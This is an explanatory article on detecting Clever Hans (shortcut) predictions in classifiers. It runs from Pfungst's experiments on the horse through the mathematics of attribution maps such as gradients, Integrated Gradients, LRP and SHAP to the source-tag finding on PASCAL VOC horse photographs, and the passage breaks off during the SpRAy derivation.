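# Detecting Clever Hans predictions: attribution maps compared with interventional tests

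## The horse Clever Hans and the question asked of classifiers

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "horse" and "car", or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A *Clever Hans prediction* is a correct output that depends on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not a valid reason for it. For example, if most of the watermarked photographs in a collection show horses, a classifier may learn to return "horse" wherever the watermark appears, and it will usually be right. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for such a cue, which predicts the answer in the data at hand but would not do so elsewhere.

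Two kinds of evidence help find these predictions. An *attribution map* (also called a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap) gives each part of one input a score meant to express how much that part mattered to the output. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one feature of the input or to one of the model's intermediate values. The experimenter holds everything else fixed and measures how the output changes. Interventions are the much older method, and a psychologist used them in 1904 to explain the behavior of the horse that gave the effect its name.

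### The experiments on the horse

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching the horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. He exhibited Hans free of charge in a Berlin courtyard around noon each day. Hans tapped out numbers with its right forefoot and nodded or shook its head for yes and no. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, it tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. In September 1904, thirteen people examined the performance, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body. They unanimously declared that they had found no tricks, and they also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a secret code seem unlikely.

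In *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst (1911) reported the experiments that followed in October and November. He first showed Hans cards with numerals that no person present could see, and in 49 such trials the horse tapped the right number 8% of the time. He mixed in 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and Hans was right in 98% of those. When von Osten asked about a card showing 8, Hans tapped 14 while von Osten did not know the number and 8 once he did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the sum, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

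Others had already asked Hans questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, but only in single trials, and a single failure proves little about a horse that may be tired or bad-tempered. Mixing these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer ruled out that explanation. The horse's admirers could then argue only that Hans sensed the questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him and played pranks.

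Pfungst next looked for the sense through which the questioner's knowledge reached the horse, and planned to block sight, hearing, smell and touch in turn, starting with sight. Hans wore blinders, and the questioner stood to his right, out of view, and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that the observers could not always tell whether the horse had succeeded, so they counted the undecided trials separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

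| | Questioner not seen | Undecided | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blinders (108 trials) | 24% of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |
| Large blinders (102 trials) | 6% of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |

Von Osten had at first allowed only the small blinders, which stood out at an angle and covered just the rear part of the horse's field of view. In more than a third of the trials with them, it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner, and he answered most of those correctly. Counting these trials as blind, as von Osten did, gives 34 right answers in 64 and suggests that Hans did not need to see. C. G. Schillings, a zoologist who often exhibited Hans, got right answers in half of his own trials with the small blinders. In December 1904 a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on, probably based on similar trials. An intervention that leaves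 part of the cue in place can make it look as if the subject does not use the cue.

Hans wore the same large blinders, 15 centimetres square, whether or not it could see the questioner, so only its view of the questioner changed. It was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner, which suggests that the strange gear alone did not cause its failures.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, and the horse drew back its foot. Hans stopped on cue even when the questioner had turned his back, which contradicts some modern retellings in which the horse reads faces. Seeing the two movements together did not prove which caused the other, so pairs of observers timed them with stopwatches. When Schillings or Pfungst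 asked the questions, the head moved first in most trials. Von Osten's movements were the smallest and hardest to time, and the observers recorded his head moving first more than half the time in only three of the six series.

Pfungst confirmed the cue by making the movements on purpose. When he only lowered his head, Hans began to tap in 29 trials out of 30. He told the horse to tap 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. The questioner knew the right answer in these trials, so pranks on ignorant questioners cannot explain the wrong ones. Pfungst had inferred the cue by watching, and producing it himself, which he called "artificial synthesis", "became the test of the correctness of analytical observation".

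### Why test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the horse's name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, after they found one that recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner.

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, the *input features*. For a photograph these are the colour values of the pixels, though "feature" can also mean something larger that the pixels make up, such as a watermark or the shape of a wing. From these numbers the classifier computes a *class score* for each category, and it predicts the category with the highest score. Developers collect examples together with the right answer for each, its *label*. A training procedure, rather than a person, then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the scores favour the right labels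 on these *training data*. Finally, the developers measure *test accuracy*, the share of right answers on examples kept out of training. They usually get the training and test examples by splitting one collection at random.

A random split gives the test pictures the same accidental patterns as the training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple adjustable units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and test pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three give the same answers on the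 test pictures, so test accuracy can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

A shortcut can also raise the test score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment on recordings of emotional speech, in which researchers added a cough to every recording labeled "happy" and to no others. A model trained on the original recordings reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.761 for "happy", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the coughs, the AUC was 0.943, although the happiness in the speech was no easier to hear.

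The same thing happens when nobody plans it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation data (used to choose between models) and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. Accuracy then stays high throughout development but can drop sharply on data without the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could make a fair guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

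Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, since, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, systematic biases persist in very large datasets. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) documents the same problem in models trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), a study of programs that flag unusual inputs, traces the problem less to the data than to the structure of the models, which kept them from detecting the relevant features even with vast amounts of data.

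Hans's public exhibitions had the same flaw as testing a classifier on a random split of its data. Questioners nearly always knew the answer, so their head movements nearly always coincided with the right number of taps. Pfungst separated the two by asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer. A developer can do the same by testing on pictures in which the stars and moons have swapped places. But the developer must first suspect that position is the cue, and a real photograph contains many possible cues.

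### Reliance, informativeness and acceptability

Once someone does suspect a cue, three separate questions arise, and evidence on one of them does not answer the others.

A model *relies* on a feature if its output changes when an intervention changes that feature. One can run a *deletion test*, which removes the suspected cue from an input that has it, or an *insertion test*, which adds the cue to an input that lacks it. Putting blinders on Hans was a deletion test, and deliberately jerking the head at the wrong count was close to an insertion test. With classifiers, one must also state which output is meant. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that receives *x* and an irrelevant *y*, each 0 or 1, and must report the value of *x*. The model computes a score *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, switching *y* from 0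 to 1 raises *z* from 1 to 1.3, and the answer stays the same. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0 whatever *y* is. The score therefore relies on *y*, and a map that explains the score could reasonably mark *y* as important, even though *y* never changes the answer.

A cue is an *informative feature* if it goes with the right label in the data, whether or not a given model uses it. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which Liu and colleagues classified recordings of speech as coming from people with or without Alzheimer's disease, and reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches alone. The silence must therefore carry information about the label, presumably because of differences in how the recordings were made. This does not show that a classifier given the whole recording relies on the silence.

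Von Osten's head movement was informative in this sense, and he was not unusual in making it. Pfungst later played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people, one at a time, concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement when he reached the right count. The movements were rarely as large as a millimetre, and none of the participants worked out what he was watching for.

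A cue can predict the label because of a real pattern in the world or because of how people collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of birds. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of data collection. Water will therefore still predict waterbirds in most new photographs, but the signature will not.

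Whether a cue is an acceptable reason for a classifier's answer depends on what people want the classifier to do, so they cannot settle it from the model or the data alone. A classifier meant to recognise kinds of bird should not rely on the background. But as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes, if someone wants to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background is the right cue and the plumage is the misleading one. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and add that in medicine people may want a model to do better than human judgement. An unfamiliar cue in an X-ray is therefore not bad merely because no doctor uses it, and judging it takes someone who knows both the disease and how the hospital takes its X-rays. Although Hans's use of his cue was no evidence that he could do arithmetic, it did show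 how good his eyesight was, and Pfungst concluded that he perceived movement far better than the average person.

Vandenburgh compares a classifier that is right because of the wrong feature to a stopped clock, a standard example in epistemology (the theory of knowledge). A person who reads 8:14 from the clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief and good grounds for it, but does not know the time, because the belief is true by luck. The comparison is imperfect because the person's method is sound and only the clock is faulty, whereas the classifier's method itself relies on luck.

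## How attribution maps are computed

A developer must already suspect a cue, such as the watermark, to run a deletion test, but not to compute an attribution map, which scores every part of the input at once. Different methods compute these scores with different formulas, so a high score means different things in different methods.

Let *x* be the input, with features *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for one class, such as "horse". An attribution method takes *f* and *x* and returns one score for each feature. Software usually draws these scores as a heatmap, often with red for features that raise the class score and blue for features that lower it.

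### The gradient as a very small intervention

Suppose an experimenter adds a tiny amount ε to one pixel value, leaves all the others alone, and divides the resulting change in the class score by ε. The *gradient* for that pixel is the number this ratio approaches as ε shrinks to zero:

∂f/∂xᵢ = limit, as ε → 0, of [f(x with ε added to xᵢ) − f(x)] / ε

If a pixel's gradient is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.03. The gradient is thus the limiting case of an intervention on one feature, which links attribution maps to interventional tests. *Backpropagation*, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes every pixel's gradient in a single backward pass from the output, so the pixels do not have to be changed one at a time.

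Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to make saliency maps for image classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a pixel with a large weight strongly affects the score. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients. Their map gives each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values, so it marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most. The absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that counts against "horse" looks the same as one that counts for it. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, although their network had learned only from labels for whole images. They got 46.4% of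 the locations wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. The maps evidently mark the right object fairly often, but that does not establish that the classifier relies on the marked pixels.

The linear approximation holds only close to the original image. Deleting a watermark changes thousands of pixel values by large amounts, whereas the gradients predict what would happen if someone faded the watermark by, say, one percent. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact relation between the two. Setting feature *i* to zero while the rest stays fixed lowers the output by

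f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x with xᵢ replaced by αxᵢ) dα

The integral is the average gradient as the feature goes from zero to its actual value, while the gradient map shows only the gradient at the actual value. If the gradient is constant over that range, as in a linear classifier, multiplying it by *xᵢ* gives the exact effect of deleting the feature. Otherwise, a feature can have a zero gradient and a large deletion effect, or the reverse.

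### Smoothing, filtering and averaging the gradient

Gradient maps often look speckled, and the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad makes *n* copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noiseₖ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose score for an image is the average of the original classifier's scores for the noisy copies. A SmoothGrad score therefore still describes the effect of a very small change to a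 pixel, but on the blurred classifier. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the same averaging also makes maps from other methods more visually coherent. More coherent maps may or may not have greater *faithfulness*, the degree to which a map matches what the classifier computes.

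Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Most of the networks in question contain *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. When ordinary backpropagation reaches a ReLU with input *z*, it lets the backward signal *R* through if *z* was positive and blocks it if not. Guided Backpropagation adds another condition:

signal passed back = R if z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0

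Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that discarding negative signals can hide features that count against the class. The scores are also no longer gradients of the class score, so they do not predict the effect of any small change to the input. The resulting maps look crisp, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that they stay almost the same when random numbers replace the network's trained weights.

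Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A *convolutional network*, the standard kind of image classifier in this research, slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and each detector produces a *feature map*, a grid that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of these maps, which have far fewer positions than the photograph has pixels. It weights each map *Aₖ* by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its entries, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

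cₖ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ cₖ × Aₖ)

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The map can show that a lower corner mattered but not which letters in it did. The averaging can also lose information. If a stronger response from one detector in the left half of the picture would raise the horse score, and one in the right half would lower it equally, the average gradient is zero and the detector contributes nothing to the map. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM, a variant that drops the averaging for this reason.

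### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to explain why one might multiply a gradient by the value of its feature. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is much better put into the second. But if a person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call scores like the gradients *local* and scores like the products *global*, although both concern a single input.

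The corresponding attribution method, *gradient times input*, uses the formula

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a nonlinear network, however, the products of gradient and input need not add up to anything meaningful. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10, and the input minus 10 after that. When the input is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, yet the input's score is 10.1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes an error in the other direction. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its one feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though setting the feature to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this flattening *saturation*.

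*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a whole series of inputs. The series starts from a *baseline* *x′*, a reference input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program generates a series of images that brighten in equal steps from black to the full photograph. It computes the gradient for each image, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the result within 5% of the exact integral. With a black baseline and a single step at the photograph itself, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

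The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and it means each score can be read as a share of that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. They report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. They also applied it to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" received a high score as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which looks like a shortcut.

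Completeness does not determine how to divide the gap among the features. There is one prediction and as many unknown scores as features, so infinitely many sets of scores add up correctly (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few further requirements single out Integrated Gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions under which the method is unique.

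The user has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function *x₁* × *x₂* at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives *x₁* 0 and *x₂* 1, because only *x₂* differs from the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is zero for every black pixel, so a black watermark in a photograph scores exactly zero however strongly the classifier responds to it. Alternatives include the average training image, a blurred copy of the photograph, and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. The dimmed images between the baseline and the photograph can also be off-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the gradients on them may have little to do with the classifier's normal behavior.

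### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to find the source tag on the horse photographs. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

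On the forward pass, unit *i* has the activation *xᵢ* and sends *zᵢⱼ* = *xᵢ* × *wᵢⱼ* to unit *j* in the next layer, where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection. Unit *j* adds up everything it receives, along with a constant *bⱼ* called its *bias*, to get a total *zⱼ*. On the backward pass, unit *j* has a relevance *Rⱼ* and returns it in the same proportions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one neighbour and 1 from another, it returns 4 and 2. If it received 3 and −1, it returns 9 and −3, so a neighbour that pushed against the total gets negative relevance. In both cases the returned amounts add up to 6. Since this happens at every unit, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the class score:

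Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x)

Bach and colleagues call this the *conservation* property. It holds exactly only when the biases are zero, because a bias absorbs or adds some relevance. A denominator close to zero would produce enormous scores, so the variant called ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator's absolute value, which also absorbs a little relevance.

Bach and colleagues show that a map can satisfy conservation without being sensible. For example, one could divide the class score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The scores would add up correctly, but all would have the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count against the class. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same prediction can differ. Some rules treat positive and negative contributions separately, and practitioners often use different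 rules for different layers.

For networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Ancona and colleagues prove this by working backward from the output. Suppose that every unit *j* in some layer has relevance *xⱼ* × ∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is *f* itself. A ReLU that is switched on passes its total along unchanged, so *xⱼ* = *zⱼ*, and one that is switched off has zero activation and therefore zero relevance. When one puts this into the redistribution rule, *xⱼ* and *zⱼ* cancel, and

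Rᵢ = xᵢ × (sum over the switched-on units j of wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The last step is the ordinary chain rule. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, down to the pixels. The proof holds even when the biases are nonzero.

Lapuschkin and colleagues contrast LRP with gradient maps because LRP explains the output itself and not its local variation. In a ReLU network, however, ε-LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it has the same saturation problem. The equivalence fails with certain other units, such as sigmoids, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then failed to produce meaningful maps. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids saturation by passing back differences between each unit's activation on the input and on a baseline. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually comes close to Integrated Gradients in a single backward pass, though not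 in networks that multiply features together.

### Methods that query the model on altered inputs

Other methods change the input and measure how the classifier's output changes, without using the classifier's internals. The simplest version is *occlusion*. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one portion of an image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. The resulting map depends on the size of the patch used to cover the image. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the grey patches were large.

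LIME covers random combinations of image regions, records the class score for each altered image, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible. Altered images that resemble the original more closely get more weight in the fit. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores, which depend on how LIME covers the regions and measures resemblance.

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Start from a baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when each feature arrives. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

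φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* runs over every set of features that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of the features. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ outputs, so software for large inputs uses a sample or an approximation.

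SHAP scores also add up to the gap between the output and a baseline output, but they may divide it differently from Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(*x₁*, *x₂*) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x₁* because it is the smaller number at every step from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule gives each feature 0.5 because whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

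An experiment by Ancona and colleagues shows that it can matter whether pixels are changed one at a time or together. They ranked the pixels of a handwritten zero by occluding one pixel at a time and, separately, by Integrated Gradients, then blacked out pixels in the order of each ranking. The output changed faster with the occlusion ranking at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion better explains each pixel on its own, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of several pixels together. They suggest that no single white pixel in the middle of the image matters much, but that deleting several at once lowers the score.

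### A worked example: a horse with a watermark

Consider a classifier whose "horse" score depends on just two features. Let *h* be 1 if a horse is visible and 0 if not, and let *w* be 1 if the picture has a watermark and 0 if not. The score is

f = min(1, h + w)

Either cue alone gives a full score, and adding the other does not raise it. Shrikumar and colleagues use a function of this form to illustrate saturation. In a photograph with both a horse and a watermark, *h* = *w* = 1 and the score is 1, and the question is how much the watermark matters.

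The gradient is 0 for both features. Lowering *w* from 1 to 0.99 lowers *h* + *w* from 2 to 1.99, which is still above 1, so the score does not change. Gradient times input is therefore also 0. SmoothGrad is close to 0, because with noise at 20% of the feature's range the sum falls below 1 in fewer than one noisy copy in a thousand. ε-LRP also gives 0. A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − *h* − *w*), and for this photograph its one ReLU outputs 0. The whole score comes from the constant 1, a bias that absorbs all the relevance, so none reaches the horse or the watermark.

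Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline raises both features together from 0 to 1, so at a fraction α of the way, *h* = *w* = α and the score is min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to *w* is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. The gradient is undefined at α = 1/2, but a single point does not affect the average. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline, 1 − 0, gives *w* an attribution of 0.5. The same calculation gives the horse 0.5, and the two add up to 1, the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, as completeness requires. SHAP gives the same values here, since the first feature added gets credit for the whole rise and each feature comes first in half of the orderings.

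If we intervene on a picture with both cues by deleting only the watermark, *h* stays at 1 and so does the score. Deleting only the horse also leaves the score at 1. But adding the watermark to a picture with neither cue raises the score from 0 to 1.

The gradient and the deletion effect are both 0 here, but for different reasons. The gradient is 0 because a tiny change stays within the flat part of the function, and the deletion effect is 0 because the horse alone is enough for the full score. The two results differ if both cues are weakened slightly, so that the score is min(1, 0.6*h* + 0.6*w*).

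| Procedure | Result for the watermark, min(1, h + w) | Result for the watermark, min(1, 0.6h + 0.6w) | Quantity it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit of change |
| Deletion test | 0 | 0.4 | Drop in score when the watermark goes and the horse stays |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the gap between this picture and an empty one |
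| Insertion test, empty picture | 1 | 0.6 | Rise in score when the watermark is the only cue |

These four procedures produce different results for the same watermark, though none of them contains an error. How a developer should handle the watermark depends on which quantity matters. For the original function, the deletion test shows that this photograph would still count as a horse without its watermark. The insertion test shows something the deletion test does not, which is that a watermarked car, with *h* = 0 and *w* = 1, would also get a full horse score.

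Integrated Gradients reveals the watermark with a score of 0.5, whereas the gradient does not reveal it. Removing the watermark would not halve the horse score, however, because this classifier needs only one of the two cues for a full score. Removal would halve the score of a different classifier, *f* = 0.5*h* + 0.5*w*, which needs both cues for a full score. Both classifiers get exactly the same Integrated Gradients scores for this photograph, so the map cannot distinguish them.

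The map agrees with the deletion test if the baseline is the same photograph without its watermark. Only the watermark's pixels then differ from the baseline, so by completeness their scores add up to the effect of the deletion, which is 0 in the original example. But the developer must already suspect the watermark to make this baseline.

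## Shortcuts found with heatmaps and confirmed by editing images

In the best-known successes with attribution maps, researchers had no particular cue in mind when they computed the maps. They noticed high scores in an odd place, then edited images to test whether the classifier relied on what was there. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the source tag on horse photographs.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

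PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Each is labelled with the kinds of object it contains, out of 20 kinds such as horses, boats and people. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on it. The first was a *Fisher vector* classifier, a type common before neural networks became the standard. It describes the edges in many small patches of an image, summarises how these patches differ from 256 typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier for each kind of object. It makes one summary for the whole image and one for each of seven smaller areas, so a patch can count for more in one part of the image than in another. The second was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on PASCAL VOC photographs.

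The two classifiers were about equally good at finding horses. The usual measure is *average precision*, which is 100% if every picture that contains the object gets a higher score than every picture that does not. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.5% and the network 81.6%. The network did better on average over all 20 kinds of object (72.1% against 60.0%) and on sheep (74.0% against 49.6%). These scores would have given readers reason to worry about how the Fisher vector classifier handled sheep, but not horses.

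In the LRP maps for the horse pictures, the network's highest scores lay on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the highest scores in some photographs lay in the lower left corner, on a small tag that gave the picture's source. The researchers found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. These pictures came from the same horse-themed image website. People had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

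The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari on a green meadow. The table gives the Fisher vector classifier's predictions.

| | With the source tag | Without the source tag |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | "Horse" | Not "horse" |
| Picture of a Ferrari | "Horse" | Not "horse" |

In these four pictures the answer followed the tag, not the animal. Damage from the editing is unlikely to explain this, although the patch left by cutting out a tag might cause a classifier to miss the horse. The network's output hardly changed when the tag disappeared, so the edit had not spoiled the view of the horse. Adding the tag to the Ferrari also produced the specific answer "horse", which general damage to a picture would not do.

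These edits were made to individual photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared pictures with and without a tag across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network found about the same share of both. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit, because pictures from one website may resemble each other in other ways. The tag also can't account for all of the classifier's success, since about four fifths of the horse pictures have none. Many of the untagged pictures come from horse shows, and their heatmaps highlighted the hurdles.

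The hurdles also show why comparing groups of images can mislead. Both classifiers recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But these pictures usually showed the horse from the front in mid-jump, so it looked tall and narrow, and the network was very good at recognising tall, narrow horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles. This is plausible, but removing the hurdles from the images would have been a better test.

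The network is a useful comparison but not a matched control. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why it ignored the tag. ImageNet has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network had learned what horses look like before it saw any tags. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the small PASCAL VOC collection, and its separate summaries for different areas made it easy to give the bottom of the picture a large weight. The researchers also used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which could explain part of the difference between their maps. The edits don't have this problem because they compare each classifier's outputs, not maps.

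An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), found a similar pattern with boats. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the water and the network's maps highlighted the boat, although their average precisions were fairly close at 70.9% and 77.2%. The researchers also tested the Fisher vector maps by replacing regions of a picture with random content, starting with the region that had the highest LRP score. The class score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the maps carry information about what the classifier responds to. However, a map can pass this test and still give a high score to some region that doesn't matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues later tried the two classifiers on a shipwreck lying on land. The network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat, while the Fisher vector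 classifier classified the image as an aeroplane.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is impractical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person only needs to look at a few from each.

1. A program computes the LRP map of every picture in one class.
2. It shrinks each map to the same 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores within each cell. Grids between 5 × 5 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
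3. It links each map to the maps that resemble it most. With *n* maps, each one gets links to its log(*n*) nearest neighbours.
4. It works out how many groups the links form, and assigns each map to a group.
5. A person looks at the groups and decides what the maps in each have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the *graph Laplacian*. Let *wᵢⱼ* be 1 if maps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise. *W* is the matrix of these values, *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, and the Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*. If we give each map *i* some number *vᵢ*, then

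vᵀLv = sum over all linked pairs of (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

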